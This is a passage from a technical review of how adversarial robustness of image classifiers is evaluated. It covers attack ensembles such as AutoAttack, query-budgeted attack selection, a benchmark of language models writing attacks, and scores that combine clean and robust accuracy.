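They then gave the attacks robust surrogates. This raised BASES's success rate against Swin-L, one of the strongest defended models, from 1.3% to 12.6%, but lowered it against the undefended ResNet-50 from 81.1% to 17.9%. The new surrogates for BASES included Swin-B, a smaller model trained by the same researchers as Swin-L, which may explain some of the improvement on Swin-L. This can't be the only reason, because GHOST, a transfer attack that used only an unrelated robust surrogate, also improved, from 0.5%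 to 8.2%.

A comparison on robust models should therefore include robust surrogates. Otherwise, a low success rate may be due more to a poor choice of surrogate than to a weak attack or a strong defence.

### Attacks written by language models

People wrote all the attacks described so far. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measures how well a language model can write its own. In this white-box test, the model gets a defence's source code, a working version of the defended classifier, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images. It has to produce altered versions of those images that stay within the budget.

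The benchmark has 51 implementations of published defences and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. Its main result is a curve of each defence's robust accuracy, sorted from lowest to highest. A language model that writes better attacks gets a lower curve. The benchmark sorts each set of results separately, so the same defence can be at different positions on two curves.

For anyone who needs a single number, the researchers suggest two:

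- the average robust accuracy over all defences
- the number of defences whose robust accuracy falls below half their clean accuracy

Average accuracy under attack and the number of defences broken can rank language models differently. Suppose ten defences each have a clean accuracy of 80%. Model X's attacks reduce all ten to 42%, while model Y's reduce four to zero and leave six unchanged. X does better on average accuracy (42% against 48%, where lower is better), but by the benchmark's rule Y breaks four defences and X breaks none. The sorted curves would show this difference.

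The average accuracy also needs a baseline. An attack that returned the original images unchanged would leave it at 85.8%, so a score of 80% would be a drop of only 5.8 percentage points.

In the original results, from March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on the published defences, breaking 11 of the 51 and reducing their average robust accuracy to 63.5%. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke only six of these, but it broke 18 of the 24 simplified defences, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 13. These scores are too old to show what the language models of late 2026 can do.

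The benchmark also tests programming skill, as well as skill at designing attacks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet converted only 31 of the 51 defences into a form it could attack, and no model tested broke any of the 16 written in TensorFlow 1, an outdated software library. Carlini and colleagues found that the models kept calling functions that didn't exist in that version. A defence can therefore keep a high robust accuracy in this test just because the language model couldn't run its code.

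## Choosing a set of attacks under a limit on computation

Every attack in AttackBench sometimes missed a smaller adversarial change that another attack found, so evaluators often run several attacks and count an image as broken if any succeeds. But each added attack takes computation, and two attacks that break the same images are hardly better than one. An evaluator therefore has to decide which attacks to run and how long to run each.

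### Why one attack is not enough

Croce and Hein ran four attacks on 49 networks from papers that proposed defences. The table shows robust accuracy for five of them, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

| Defended network | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted | FAB, targeted | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
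| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 90.6% | 90.6% | 93.7% | 88.6% | 88.5% |
| Pang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 89.5% | 0% | 0% | 35.8% | 0% |
| k-Winners-Take-All, CIFAR-10 | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |
| Bilateral adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 69.6% | 29.7% | 29.1% | 66.8% | 26.9% |

An attack that does well on most networks can fail completely on another. FAB broke no images on k-Winners-Take-All, leaving its accuracy at the clean value of 79.3%. Targeted APGD was the most dependable of the four attacks. It was never more than 12 points behind the best single attack, while APGD with cross-entropy was as much as 89 points behind.

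Attacks with similar success rates can also break different images. On the last network, FAB was the strongest single attack and left 29.1% of the images unbroken, but the four attacks together left 26.9%. At least 2.2% of the images therefore withstood FAB but broke under another attack.

Under APGD, the model by Stutz and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 90%, a result that Pintor and colleagues' indicators flagged. Scionis and colleagues later attacked what appears to be the same model with a combination of attacks, and its robust accuracy was 0%.

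### AutoAttack and RobustBench

AutoAttack is the combination of these four attacks, with fixed settings:

1. APGD with cross-entropy, for one run of 100 steps.
2. APGD aimed at each of the nine most likely wrong classes in turn, for 100 steps each.
3. FAB aimed at the same nine classes, for 100 steps each.
4. Square Attack, for one run of 5,000 queries.

The second part uses a loss that Croce and Hein designed to avoid the rounding problem in very confident models. Let z₁, z₂ and z₃ be the three highest raw class scores, in order. While the image is still classified correctly, the untargeted form of the loss is

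DLR = −(z₁ − z₂) ÷ (z₁ − z₃)

DLR stands for "difference of logits ratio", where logits are the raw class scores. If the scores are 10, 7 and 4, DLR is −(10 − 7)/(10 − 4), or −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 100 would make the model look far more confident, but DLR would stay at −0.5. The targeted form replaces the second-highest score with the score of the target class, and the third-highest with the average of the third- and fourth-highest.

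AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for 48 of the 49 networks, and the difference was more than ten points for 13 of them. For the remaining network, it came within 0.03 points of a result that had taken 180 restarts of PGD.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses AutoAttack as the standard test for its ranking. Each attack in AutoAttack runs only on the images that the earlier attacks failed to break, which saves computation without changing what counts as a success. The results also vary little between random seeds, with a standard deviation in robust accuracy of at most 0.018 points over four seeds on each of four models.

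The ranking excludes models that have zero gradients, make random choices or solve an optimisation problem for every input. These features can make standard attacks fail without making a model much more robust. AutoAttack also prints a warning if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished, because this suggests gradient masking. The warning applied to k-Winners-Take-All, where 30 restarts of Square Attack then lowered robust accuracy from 18.5% to 7.4%.

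AutoAttack tests only one ε at a time, and RobustBench uses only one for each dataset and norm, such as 8/255 for CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that this ε is unrealistically large, because even simple detectors catch almost all the resulting images. RobustBench measures models without detectors, so its figures can still be right, but the criticism is a reason to test smaller values of ε too. An evaluator can do this by running AutoAttack once for each value, as *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) does with 1,024 images.

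The user also can't choose how much computation AutoAttack uses. Its settings imply roughly 9,700 forward and backward passes for an image that it never breaks, and Square Attack accounts for more than half of them. The average computation per image therefore depends mostly on how robust the model is. Someone who has less computation available has to remove parts of AutoAttack by hand, as Wang did in the study of a new final layer.

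AutoAttack doesn't estimate how much other attacks would lower the robust accuracy it reports. RobustBench lists the lowest robust accuracy reported for each model, but this can be lower than AutoAttack's result only if someone has tried another attack on that model.

### Buying queries where they help most

In *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) use a program, AutoAE, to choose the attacks. It starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the attack and number of steps that raise the success rate most per step. They built one set for ℓ∞ and one for ℓ₂, each on a single adversarially trained model, and tested them on 45 other defences. For 29 of these, they found a lower robust accuracy than anyone had reported, though the difference was often only a few hundredths of a percentage point.

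They also prove that the set's success rate is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible with the same number of steps. The proof uses the fact that an attack adds less to a large set than to a small one, because other attacks may already have broken the same images. The guarantee covers only the model and images used to build the set, and it is rather loose. If the best possible success rate were 50%, the guaranteed rate would be only about 32%.

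AutoAE is still limited to a single ε. In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues applied a similar rule to the whole robustness curve. They count each forward or backward pass as one query and use only minimum-norm attacks, which give the whole curve in one run.

The pool contains seven attacks, though not every attack works with every norm. Six already existed, namely PDPGD, PDGD, FMN, ALMA, DDN and σ-zero. The seventh, APGDmin, is a new version of APGD that adjusts ε during the run, so it doesn't have to divide its passes among separate values of ε. After a success, it shrinks ε towards the smallest successful change found so far, and after a failure it expands ε.

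Each attack runs once without a target and once towards each of the nine most likely wrong classes. Most also get five random restarts. Each run can use up to 1,000 queries, and the researchers record the best distance after every ten queries. For ℓ∞, there are four attacks, counting APGDmin's two losses separately, so the full pool is 60 runs, or up to 60,000 queries per image, which is far too many for routine use.

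The problem is to choose a number of queries for each run so that the combined set has the highest possible optimality score, averaged over a group of models. The frontier comes from the full pool. Three kinds of limit apply:

- The total must not exceed Q, the number of queries the user can afford.
- No run can have more than 1,000 queries.
- A restart needs its basic run to be in the set, and a run towards a less likely class can't have more queries than the run towards the next more likely one.

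There are far too many combinations to try them all, so the researchers use a greedy rule. At each step, the program considers raising any run to any higher multiple of 100 queries. It chooses the change with the largest value of

(new score − old score) ÷ (queries added)

Suppose Q is 1,000 and the set so far consists of attack F with 400 queries, which gives a score of 94.0%. The program considers these changes:

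| Change | Queries added | New score | Gain per 100 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend F to 600 | 200 | 94.6% | 0.3 points |
| Add G with 100 | 100 | 95.0% | 1.0 point |
| Add G with 500 | 500 | 97.0% | 0.6 points |
| Add H with 700 | 700 | not allowed | – |

The program adds G with 100 queries, although 500 would raise the score more. Adding H would exceed the limit by taking the total to 1,100. The program then recalculates every gain. Extending G to 500 would now add 2.0 points for 400 queries, or 0.5 per 100. Extending F might add only 0.1 per 100, because G has already found smaller changes for some of the same images. The program therefore extends G, continuing the run from where it stopped so that no queries are wasted.

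Scionis and colleagues don't claim a guarantee like AutoAE's. Their score has diminishing returns, as AutoAE's does, but Liu and colleagues' proof also needs every run to be available from the start. In Scionis and colleagues' method, a very useful restart could depend on a basic run that adds nothing to the score, and a rule that considers only the next change would never select that restart.

### Sets at three prices

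The greedy rule only ever adds queries, so the researchers saved the set when it reached 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000. Each set contains the one before it. A user can run the smallest set first and later continue the same runs up to the next size. For ℓ∞, the queries were divided as follows, with restarts and targeted runs included:

| Attack | 4,000 | 8,000 | 12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMN | 800 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
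| APGDmin, cross-entropy | 800 | 2,800 | 3,200 |
| APGDmin, DLR | 2,400 | 4,200 | 4,300 |
| PDPGD | 0 | 0 | 3,500 |

Restarts use 8,700 of the 12,000 queries in the largest set. Dividing the queries equally among the attacks would have been wasteful. Under ℓ₁, for instance, FMN gets 300 queries in all three sets because additional queries would bring too little benefit.

None of the ℓ₂ sets includes DDN, although it was among the leading ℓ₂ attacks in AttackBench. The two studies used different models and limits, so their results aren't directly comparable. An attack can also do very well alone but add little to a set if the other attacks find equally small changes on the same images.

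The smaller sets can also save work when comparing defences. Suppose an evaluator has tested an established defence with 12,000 queries and a new one with 4,000. If the new defence's curve is already lower everywhere, the evaluator can stop, because more queries can only lower that curve further. This settles the comparison under the 12,000-query set, though a stronger attack might still lower the established defence's curve.

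### The test on held-out models

Scionis and colleagues used 30 defended models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, with 1,000 images for each. They built the sets on 17 models and held out the other 13 for testing. The table gives average optimality scores on the held-out models. Its last column shows the number of models on which the largest set matched or beat AutoAttack.

| Norm | AutoAttack | 4,000 queries | 12,000 queries | Matched or beat AutoAttack |
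|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ₁ | 97.8% | 97.8% | 98.9% | 13 of 13 |
| ℓ₂ | 97.1% | 98.8% | 99.6% | 12 of 13 |
| ℓ∞ | 99.2% | 99.3% | 99.6% | 10 of 13 |

The largest gap was under ℓ₂ on an ImageNet model labelled I3, where the 12,000-query set scored 98.42% and AutoAttack scored 93.67%. AutoAttack still scored higher under ℓ∞ on another ImageNet model, I6, with 99.55% against 99.37%. The comparison includes no ℓ₀ version of AutoAttack. The largest set scored at least 98.1% on every held-out model under that norm.

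The average scores on the training and held-out models differed by less than 0.4 points, so the sets carried over well to the held-out models. However, nine of the 13 held-out models came from the same paper or developers as a training model. On the other four, the largest set still beat AutoAttack under all three norms, which is better evidence that the choice of attacks generalises.

### Is the comparison even?

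AutoAttack doesn't produce a curve, so the researchers had to construct one. They ran AutoAttack on each model at ten values of ε: nine percentiles of the frontier distances and RobustBench's usual budget. They then joined the results with straight lines, which overstate the area where the true curve is below them and understate it where the curve is above them.

The error could be large at the end of the curve, where a few hard images may need very large changes. Suppose AutoAttack leaves 10% of the images unbroken at ε = 6, 1% at ε = 10 and none at ε = 20. If no test falls between 6 and 20, the straight line gives an area of 0.70 for this stretch instead of about 0.27. With a clean accuracy of 100% and a frontier area of 4, this would lower AutoAttack's score by 2.7 points, more than most of the gaps in the experiment. Testing a few more values of ε near the end would show how much this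 error affects the scores.

Interpolation can't explain the whole lead on I3. AutoAttack's result is exact at the usual ℓ₂ budget of 3, where it left 20.3% of the images unbroken. The 12,000-query set left 15.5%, or 48 fewer images out of 1,000, and even the 4,000-query set left only 16.8%.

At the usual budgets, the largest set matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 held-out models under ℓ₂ and on ten under ℓ₁. Under ℓ∞, the norm that RobustBench covers most, it did so on only five and was 0.2 points worse on average. The comparison somewhat favours AutoAttack, because most of its parts are designed for a fixed budget, whereas the greedy rule chooses attacks for the whole curve.

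Another concern is that the frontier comes from the same pool of attacks as the new sets, and that pool doesn't include AutoAttack. This has little effect on the ranking, because once ε₀, the end of the curve, is fixed, the method with the smaller area gets the higher score wherever the frontier lies. The shared pool matters more when interpreting a score of 99%, because every attack in it may have missed smaller adversarial perturbations.

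This is most likely with gradient masking, because every attack in the pool uses gradients. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their sets can't properly evaluate defences that hide or distort gradients. On k-Winners-Take-All, Square Attack lowered the robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack from about 32% to 18.5%. A gradient-only set could score close to 100% on such a model because the frontier would miss the same adversarial examples as the set. Adding Square Attack to the pool would be a sensible improvement, and the researchers note that their method allows it.

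The new sets and AutoAttack also use different numbers of queries. At a single ε, AutoAttack averaged between 192 and 7,006 queries per image on the held-out models, so the 12,000-query set always used more. But AutoAttack needs a separate run for each ε. If the nine percentiles were evenly spaced, about half the images would still be correctly classified after an average run, and the ten runs together would take roughly 50,000 queries per image. The new sets therefore need far fewer queries to draw a curve, while AutoAttack often needs fewer to measure accuracy at a single ε. These counts exclude the computation used to build the sets, which required running the full pool of attacks on all 17 training models. Users of the published sets don't have to repeat this.

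### Making a single attack cheaper

*Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, AAAI 2025) keeps the fixed ε and tries to replace AutoAttack with a single attack that needs little computation. It reports that AutoAttack took about 115 and 177 hours on one graphics card for the top two models in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking.

The Constraint Relaxation Attack lets the search temporarily leave the allowed ball, to try to get past poor local maxima. With a budget ε of 8/255, it allows changes of up to 12/255 for the first ten steps. It then returns to 8/255, except for a single step at which it limits changes to 4/255. After 30 steps, it repeats the cycle with half the variation, from 10/255 down to 6/255, and so on. At every step, it also brings a copy of the image back within ε and stops if that copy fools the model, so the final adversarial example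 always stays within the budget.

The attack gave a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on 95 of 105 RobustBench models under ℓ∞, with 38.3 times fewer forward passes and 15.9 times fewer backward passes on average. The gains in strength were small. On the top CIFAR-10 model, for example, robust accuracy fell from 73.71% with AutoAttack to 73.59%, a difference of 12 images out of 10,000.

On another model, the attack broke every image that AutoAttack broke and 18 more. Pan and colleagues then ran AutoAttack on those 18 images with 100 different seeds. It failed on ten of them with every seed, and its average success rate over all 18 was about 13%. Another run of AutoAttack would therefore break only two or three of them on average, so most of the small lead isn't due to chance.

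Much of the saving comes from running fewer attacks. On the same model, AutoAttack used 6,666 passes per image and left 67.73% of the images unbroken. Its targeted APGD attack alone used 1,291 passes and left 67.78% unbroken, so the other three attacks took about 80% of the computation to lower the result by 0.05 percentage points. One of those three, Square Attack, looks wasteful here because RobustBench excludes many of the models on which it would be most useful. Its main use is as a safeguard when gradient-based attacks fail, and the Constraint Relaxation Attack doesn't provide that safeguard because it relies on gradients.

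The relaxation contributes less than the paper's title suggests. Without it, the attack left the top model with 73.71% robust accuracy, the same as AutoAttack, and came within 0.1 points of AutoAttack on five other models. Relaxing the budget then improved the results by 0.1 to 0.3 points. The attack's low use of computation must come mainly from the rest of its design, such as stopping at the first success and restarting only on images that were close to being misclassified.

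The reported number of backward passes also seems too low for the settings. An image on which the attack fails should go through at least 150 steps, each with a backward pass. The attack failed on 73.59% of the images for the top model, so the average should be at least 110 backward passes, but the reported average is 65. The program may stop attacking some images earlier than described. Even several times the reported computation would be well below AutoAttack's 1,431 backward and 5,810 forward passes.

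A common way to save computation is to give up early on images that seem hard to attack. According to its abstract on Wizwand, Adaptive Auto Attack does this automatically, and it reached lower robust accuracies than existing methods on nearly 50 defences with about a tenth of the steps. The risk is that an image that seems hard for one attack can be easy for another, as with the MNIST images that withstood 100 runs of PGD but were misclassified after one run of Square Attack.

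According to its published counts, the Constraint Relaxation Attack could test ten values of ε in roughly 2,000 passes per image, half as many as the smallest set from Scionis and colleagues needs. They left the attack out of their pool and their comparison, and Pan and colleagues tested only ℓ∞, where AutoAttack was already close to the frontier. Running both methods on the same models under ℓ₂, counting passes the same way, would show whether a carefully chosen set justifies its extra passes.

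## Scores that combine accuracy and robustness

Each model has a clean accuracy and, once tested against a set of attacks, a robust accuracy or a whole robustness curve. Defences often improve clean accuracy or robustness at the expense of the other, so many papers combine the two into a single score. These scores differ in how much lost clean accuracy a given gain in robustness can offset, so the choice of score can decide which model ranks first.

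### Clean accuracy is already part of robust accuracy

An input has to be classified correctly before an attack can break it, so

robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate on correctly classified inputs)

If a model classifies 95% of images correctly and an attack makes it misclassify 58% of those, its robust accuracy is about 40%. A low robust accuracy can therefore come from low accuracy on unattacked images, vulnerability to the attack, or both.

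The identity can fail if success means any change of prediction, which is one of the definitions that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues discuss. Changes from one wrong label to another then count as successes too. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 images right, and an attack changes its prediction on 40 of those and on 15 of the other 20, always to a wrong label. The robust accuracy is 40%, but the attack's success rate is 55%, so the identity gives 80% × 45% = 36%.

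### Scores at a single budget

The simplest score divides robust accuracy by clean accuracy. *Addressing Neural Network Robustness with Mixup and Targeted Labeling Adversarial Training* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2020) uses this ratio for attacks and for ordinary disturbances such as blur and fog. For attacks, the identity shows that the ratio is the share of correct predictions that remain correct under attack.

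Laugros and colleagues warn that the ratio does not show clean accuracy, since an untrained model that guesses would score a perfect 1. They therefore compare ratios only between models with similar clean accuracy.

Devaguptapu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Robustness*, introduced the Harmonic Robustness Score to avoid this problem. With clean accuracy C and robust accuracy A, it is

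HRS = 2CA ÷ (C + A)

The harmonic mean of clean and robust accuracy is low if either number is low. A model with 95% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy scores 0, although its ordinary average is 47.5%.

A weighted version lets the user decide which accuracy matters more:

F = (1 + β²) · CA ÷ (β²C + A)

*Defensive Few-shot Adversarial Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2019) had already proposed this formula as the F-beta score, borrowed from information retrieval. Robust accuracy gets a weight of β²/(1 + β²), which is one fifth when β is 0.5 and four fifths when β is 2. Setting β to 1 gives the Harmonic Robustness Score.

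The table shows these scores for three invented models. The guesser gives every image the same label, so no attack can change its answer, which is right for one image in ten.

| Model | Clean | Robust | Ratio | Harmonic | F, β = 0.5 | F, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 95% | 40% | 0.42 | 56.3 | 74.5 | 45.2 |
| Robust | 82% | 60% | 0.73 | 69.3 | 76.4 | 63.4 |
| Guesser | 10% | 10% | 1.00 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

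The ratio ranks the guesser first, while the other scores rank it far behind. The accurate model scores higher than the robust one only when β is below about 0.45, the value at which robust accuracy has about a sixth of the weight.

Devaguptapu and colleagues set β to 1 because they have no preference between the two accuracies, but in practice the score doesn't weight them equally. For small changes, one point of robust accuracy raises the score as much as β²(C/A)² points of clean accuracy. For the accurate model, that is about 5.6 points with β at 1 and still 1.4 with β at 0.5.

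This matters because Li and colleagues chose a beta of 0.5 on the grounds that clean inputs are more common in practice. If attackers alter one input in five, chosen at random, the accurate model will classify 84% of all inputs correctly (0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 40) and the robust one 77.6%. The F-beta score with the same weights ranks the robust model higher. Someone who knows roughly how often attacks will happen can use the ordinary weighted average, which gives the expected share of inputs classified correctly. The harmonic mean makes more sense for someone who wants to rule out models that do very badly on either measure.

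Li and colleagues' own results show how much depends on the settings. They studied networks that must recognise new classes from a few labelled examples. The table compares two such networks without adversarial training, one trained in the ordinary way and one on many small practice tasks. The attack is the fast gradient sign method. The scores for β = 1 follow from the published accuracies.

| | Ordinary training | Practice tasks |
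|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 53.6% | 70.8% |
| Robust accuracy, ε = 0.003 | 22.0% | 17.3% |
| F at ε = 0.003, β = 0.5 | 41.7 | 43.7 |
| F at ε = 0.003, β = 1 | 31.2 | 27.7 |
| Robust accuracy, ε = 0.007 | 18.3% | 7.2% |
| F at ε = 0.007, β = 0.5 | 38.7 | 25.7 |

The network trained on practice tasks scores highest only with the smaller budget and the lower β together. Li and colleagues suggest plotting the score against β to show where the ranking changes, but such a plot covers only one ε.

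Devaguptapu and colleagues also propose a version that adjusts for network size. It multiplies the harmonic score by the number of parameters in a baseline network and divides by the number in the network under test. A network twice the size of the baseline therefore needs twice the baseline's harmonic score to match it, which is impossible if the baseline scores more than 50, because the harmonic score can't exceed 100. They allow other size adjustments, and a weaker one would avoid this problem.

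### A score that uses proofs instead of attacks

Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2023), in *Adaptive Certified Training*, combine clean accuracy with certified robustness. An image's certified radius is the largest budget at which they can prove that the model's answer stays correct. A misclassified image has a radius of zero, and no radius can exceed a chosen limit, ε_max. Their Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff (ART) score is the geometric mean

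ART = √( clean accuracy × average certified radius ÷ ε_max )

The radius comes from interval bound propagation, which starts with the range of values each pixel could take within the budget, then works out the possible range of every number the network computes, layer by layer. The proof succeeds if the lowest possible score for the true class is above the highest possible score for every other class.

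Nurlanov and colleagues chose the geometric mean because its ranking of models doesn't depend on the units used for the radii. With the harmonic mean, a change of units can alter the ranking. Suppose model A has an accuracy of 0.9 and an average radius of 0.2, while B has 0.6 and 0.28. The harmonic mean puts B ahead, at 0.38 against 0.33. If a change of units triples both radii, A leads by 0.72 to 0.70. The geometric mean puts A ahead in both cases. But the choice of ε_max can still change the order of ART scores, because raising the limit raises the scores only of models with radii that had reached it.

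The average radius divided by ε_max is also the average height of the certified robustness curve between 0 and ε_max, so ART summarizes a range of budgets in a single number. Clean accuracy affects ART twice, once directly and once because misclassified images have a radius of zero.

On CIFAR-10, the researchers compared their training method with an earlier one at the same clean accuracy of 75%. The average certified radius was 18% of the limit with their method and 9% with the earlier one. ART would be about 0.37 and 0.26, so doubling the certified robustness raises the score by only 41%. Readers who care mainly about robustness will find separate figures for accuracy and robustness more informative.

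A weak attack can't inflate ART, because the calculation uses interval bounds instead of an attack. These bounds are often loose, so ART tends to underestimate robustness. Nurlanov and colleagues used the same bounds to test every method, including networks that other researchers had trained with different techniques. A tighter proof method might raise some networks' scores more than others and change the ranking.

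### Does the trade-off come from the definition of robustness?

All these scores assume that a model may have to give up some clean accuracy to become more robust. Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022) argue in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* that part of this trade-off comes from the error that adversarial training minimises.

Let p(x) be the true class probabilities for an image x, and q(x) the probabilities that the model gives. The standard robust error for one image is the largest value of

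KL( p(x) ‖ q(x′) )

over all images x′ in the ball around x. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. This error compares the model's answer at x′ with the truth at x, so it pushes the model to give the same probabilities throughout the ball.

However, the true probabilities may vary within the ball. Suppose an ambiguous handwritten digit has a 90% chance of being a 7 and a 10% chance of being a 1, while a slightly altered version has chances of 70% and 30%. A perfect model would give these probabilities, but its error on the altered digit would be 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.3), or about 0.12, because the formula still uses the original digit's probabilities as the target. A model that gave 90% and 10% for both versions would have zero error under the formula, even though its probabilities for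 the altered digit would be wrong.

Pang and colleagues replace p(x) with p(x′), so that the error compares the model with the truth at the same point. They call this the Self-Consistent Robust Error (SCORE). The perfect model then has an error of zero, and the definition no longer puts accuracy and robustness in conflict.

Pang and colleagues evaluate their models with ordinary robust accuracy, since SCORE, despite its name, isn't meant for ranking finished models. They can do so because robust accuracy depends only on the predicted label, and researchers usually assume that the true label stays the same throughout the ball. In the example, 7 is the more likely label at both points, so the perfect model counts as robust.

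Nobody knows the true probabilities for real images, so SCORE can't be minimised directly. The researchers prove that if a true distance D replaces KL, then

|standard robust error − c| ≤ SCORE ≤ standard robust error + c

where c measures how much the true probabilities vary within the balls. Reducing the standard error therefore helps at first, but pushing it below c forces SCORE to rise again. In a one-dimensional example where they could calculate everything, SCORE began to rise once the standard error had fallen to about c.

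In practice, they replaced KL divergence with squared error. They applied this to TRADES, a method that trains a model to give similar outputs on original and attacked images. On CIFAR-10, a small network trained with TRADES improved from 81.5% to 83.5% clean accuracy. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 49.1% to 49.4%, a difference about the size of the variation between runs.

These results support the new loss more than the explanation for it. The theorem above is about true distances, but training with those worked less well than training with KL. Plain ℓ₂ distance reached at best 52.7% accuracy under ten-step PGD, with 78.0% clean accuracy, while KL reached 53.0% under the same attack and 82.7% clean. Only the squared version did better than KL under attack. Pang and colleagues extend their theory to cover it, but squared error may also help for other reasons, such as how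 it weights hard examples.

The trade-off also persisted. With a larger network and a million generated training images, reducing TRADES's weight on robustness from 4 to 2 raised clean accuracy from 87.9% to 89.3% and lowered robust accuracy from 61.1% to 60.1%. Pang and colleagues accept that a trade-off remains when training data are limited. Evaluators therefore still need to report both accuracies, whatever causes the trade-off.

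### Area under the robustness curve

Scoring a model over a range of budgets avoids choosing a single ε. The most direct such score is the area under the robustness curve. If the range extends to where the curve reaches zero, this area equals the average size of the smallest successful change. Inputs the model misclassifies without any change count as zero in this average, so the score also depends on clean accuracy.

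A model can have a large area and still have low accuracy on unmodified images. Suppose model J classifies 90% of unmodified images correctly, and an attack needs a change of size 1 to make it misclassify each of those. Model K classifies only 50% correctly, but each of those needs a change of size 2. The area is 0.9 for J and 1.0 for K, so K ranks higher despite its lower accuracy on unmodified images.

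The guesser's accuracy stays at 10% however large the budget is, so its area keeps growing with the range. Over budgets from 0 to 12, its area would be 1.2, larger than J's or K's. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance* (McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier score that avoids this problem by counting only the area above chance level. With ten classes, the guesser then scores zero, and J and K tie at 0.8.

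McCoppin and colleagues' own score, expected viable performance (EVP), ignores budgets at which the model would be useless. The user sets a threshold τ, the lowest acceptable accuracy, and

EVP = the area under the curve from 0 to the first ε at which accuracy falls below τ

With τ at 60%, J scores 0.9 and K scores 0. With τ at 40%, J still scores 0.9, but K scores 1.0. The threshold therefore has a large effect, but users can base it on their needs. McCoppin and colleagues give the example of sorting post by handwritten address, where an error rate above 5% might cost more than the machine saves.

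They calculated EVP for four CIFAR-10 networks under ℓ₂, one with ordinary training and three with adversarial training at different budgets. Above a threshold of about 95%, the ordinary network did best. Between 85% and 95%, the one trained with a budget of 0.25 did best, and at lower thresholds, networks trained with larger budgets did best. No network was best for every purpose, and EVP shows this if researchers report it at several thresholds.

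For users without a threshold, the paper suggests one based on how far accuracy is above chance. The formula gives 25% for ten classes and 1.7% for a thousand. Reaching these thresholds may show that a classifier has learned something, but few people would call a system with 1.7% accuracy viable.

The sharp cut-off can also make EVP unstable. If an accuracy curve falls from 72% to 70% as ε goes from 1 to 2, an error of one percentage point in accuracy shifts the ε at which the curve crosses a 71% threshold by 0.5. With 1,000 test images, sampling error alone can be that large. Calculating EVP for thresholds slightly above and below the chosen one would reveal the problem.

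EVP also requires measuring accuracy at many budgets. McCoppin and colleagues recommend intervals of at most 0.1 under ℓ₂, so EVP takes much more computation than a test at one ε. A minimum-norm attack would reduce this computation.

### Hypervolume measures confidence as well as robustness

*Exploring the Adversarial Frontier* (Guo, Gong and colleagues, 2024) also integrates over a range of budgets, but it uses the model's confidence instead of its accuracy. Confidence is measured for each image by a margin, which is the probability of the true class minus the highest probability of any other class. If the model gives the true class 0.7 and the next class 0.2, the margin is 0.5. An attack searches for the lowest margin at each of ten budgets, and negative margins count as zero. The resulting score, called the adversarial hypervolume, is approximately the average of these lowest margins over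 all budgets and images.

The hypervolume is meant to separate models with similar robust accuracy and to detect small benefits from weak defences, but it depends on confidence, which can change without any change in robustness. Multiplying all of a model's raw class scores by a constant above 1 makes the probabilities more extreme but leaves every prediction the same. With a large enough constant, the margin is close to 1 wherever the model is right, and the hypervolume approaches the area under the robustness curve divided by the largest ε. Two networks that make the same prediction on every possible image can therefore have different hypervolumes.

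Guo and colleagues' results include several such conflicts. The networks below are CIFAR-10 classifiers, tested against ℓ∞ attacks with budgets up to 8/255. Robust accuracy is measured at the largest budget.

| Network | Clean | Robust | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, with generated training images | 90.2% | 54.7% | 0.462 |
| ResNet-18, without generated images | 86.6% | 40.8% | 0.563 |
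| WideResNet-28-10 | 92.4% | 72.4% | 0.429 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 86.7% | 61.8% | 0.499 |

Removing the generated images lowered the ResNet-18's clean and robust accuracy but raised its hypervolume. Guo and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence and conclude that evaluators need both accuracy and hypervolume. Similarly, of the two larger networks, the one with the lower hypervolume has much higher clean and robust accuracy.

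Random variation in training doesn't explain these conflicts. Over ten random seeds, Guo and colleagues' ResNet-18 averaged 55.4% robust accuracy and a hypervolume of 0.463. A published ResNet-18 had higher robust accuracy (57.5%) but a lower hypervolume (0.364).

The score didn't work well for weak defences either. JPEG compression raised an undefended network's robust accuracy under ℓ₂ from 0.4% to 7.6%, but lowered its hypervolume from 0.169 to 0.052. Hypervolume is useful for studying how confidence falls during an attack, but it shouldn't be used to rank defences.

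Measures of the loss surface can also disagree with accuracy under attack, as they did for Durgule's two adversarially trained clothing classifiers. They may help explain why a model is robust, but they can't replace measuring its accuracy under attack.

### The Defense Optimality Index

Scionis and colleagues introduced the Defense Optimality Index in July 2026, together with their sets of attacks. It mirrors the optimality score for attacks. For each image, it takes the largest distance that any defence in a pool achieved, where a defence's distance is the smallest successful change that the attacks found against it. These largest distances form the defence frontier, the curve of an imaginary model that is always as robust as the best real one. Then

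Defense Optimality Index = area under the model's curve ÷ area under the defence frontier

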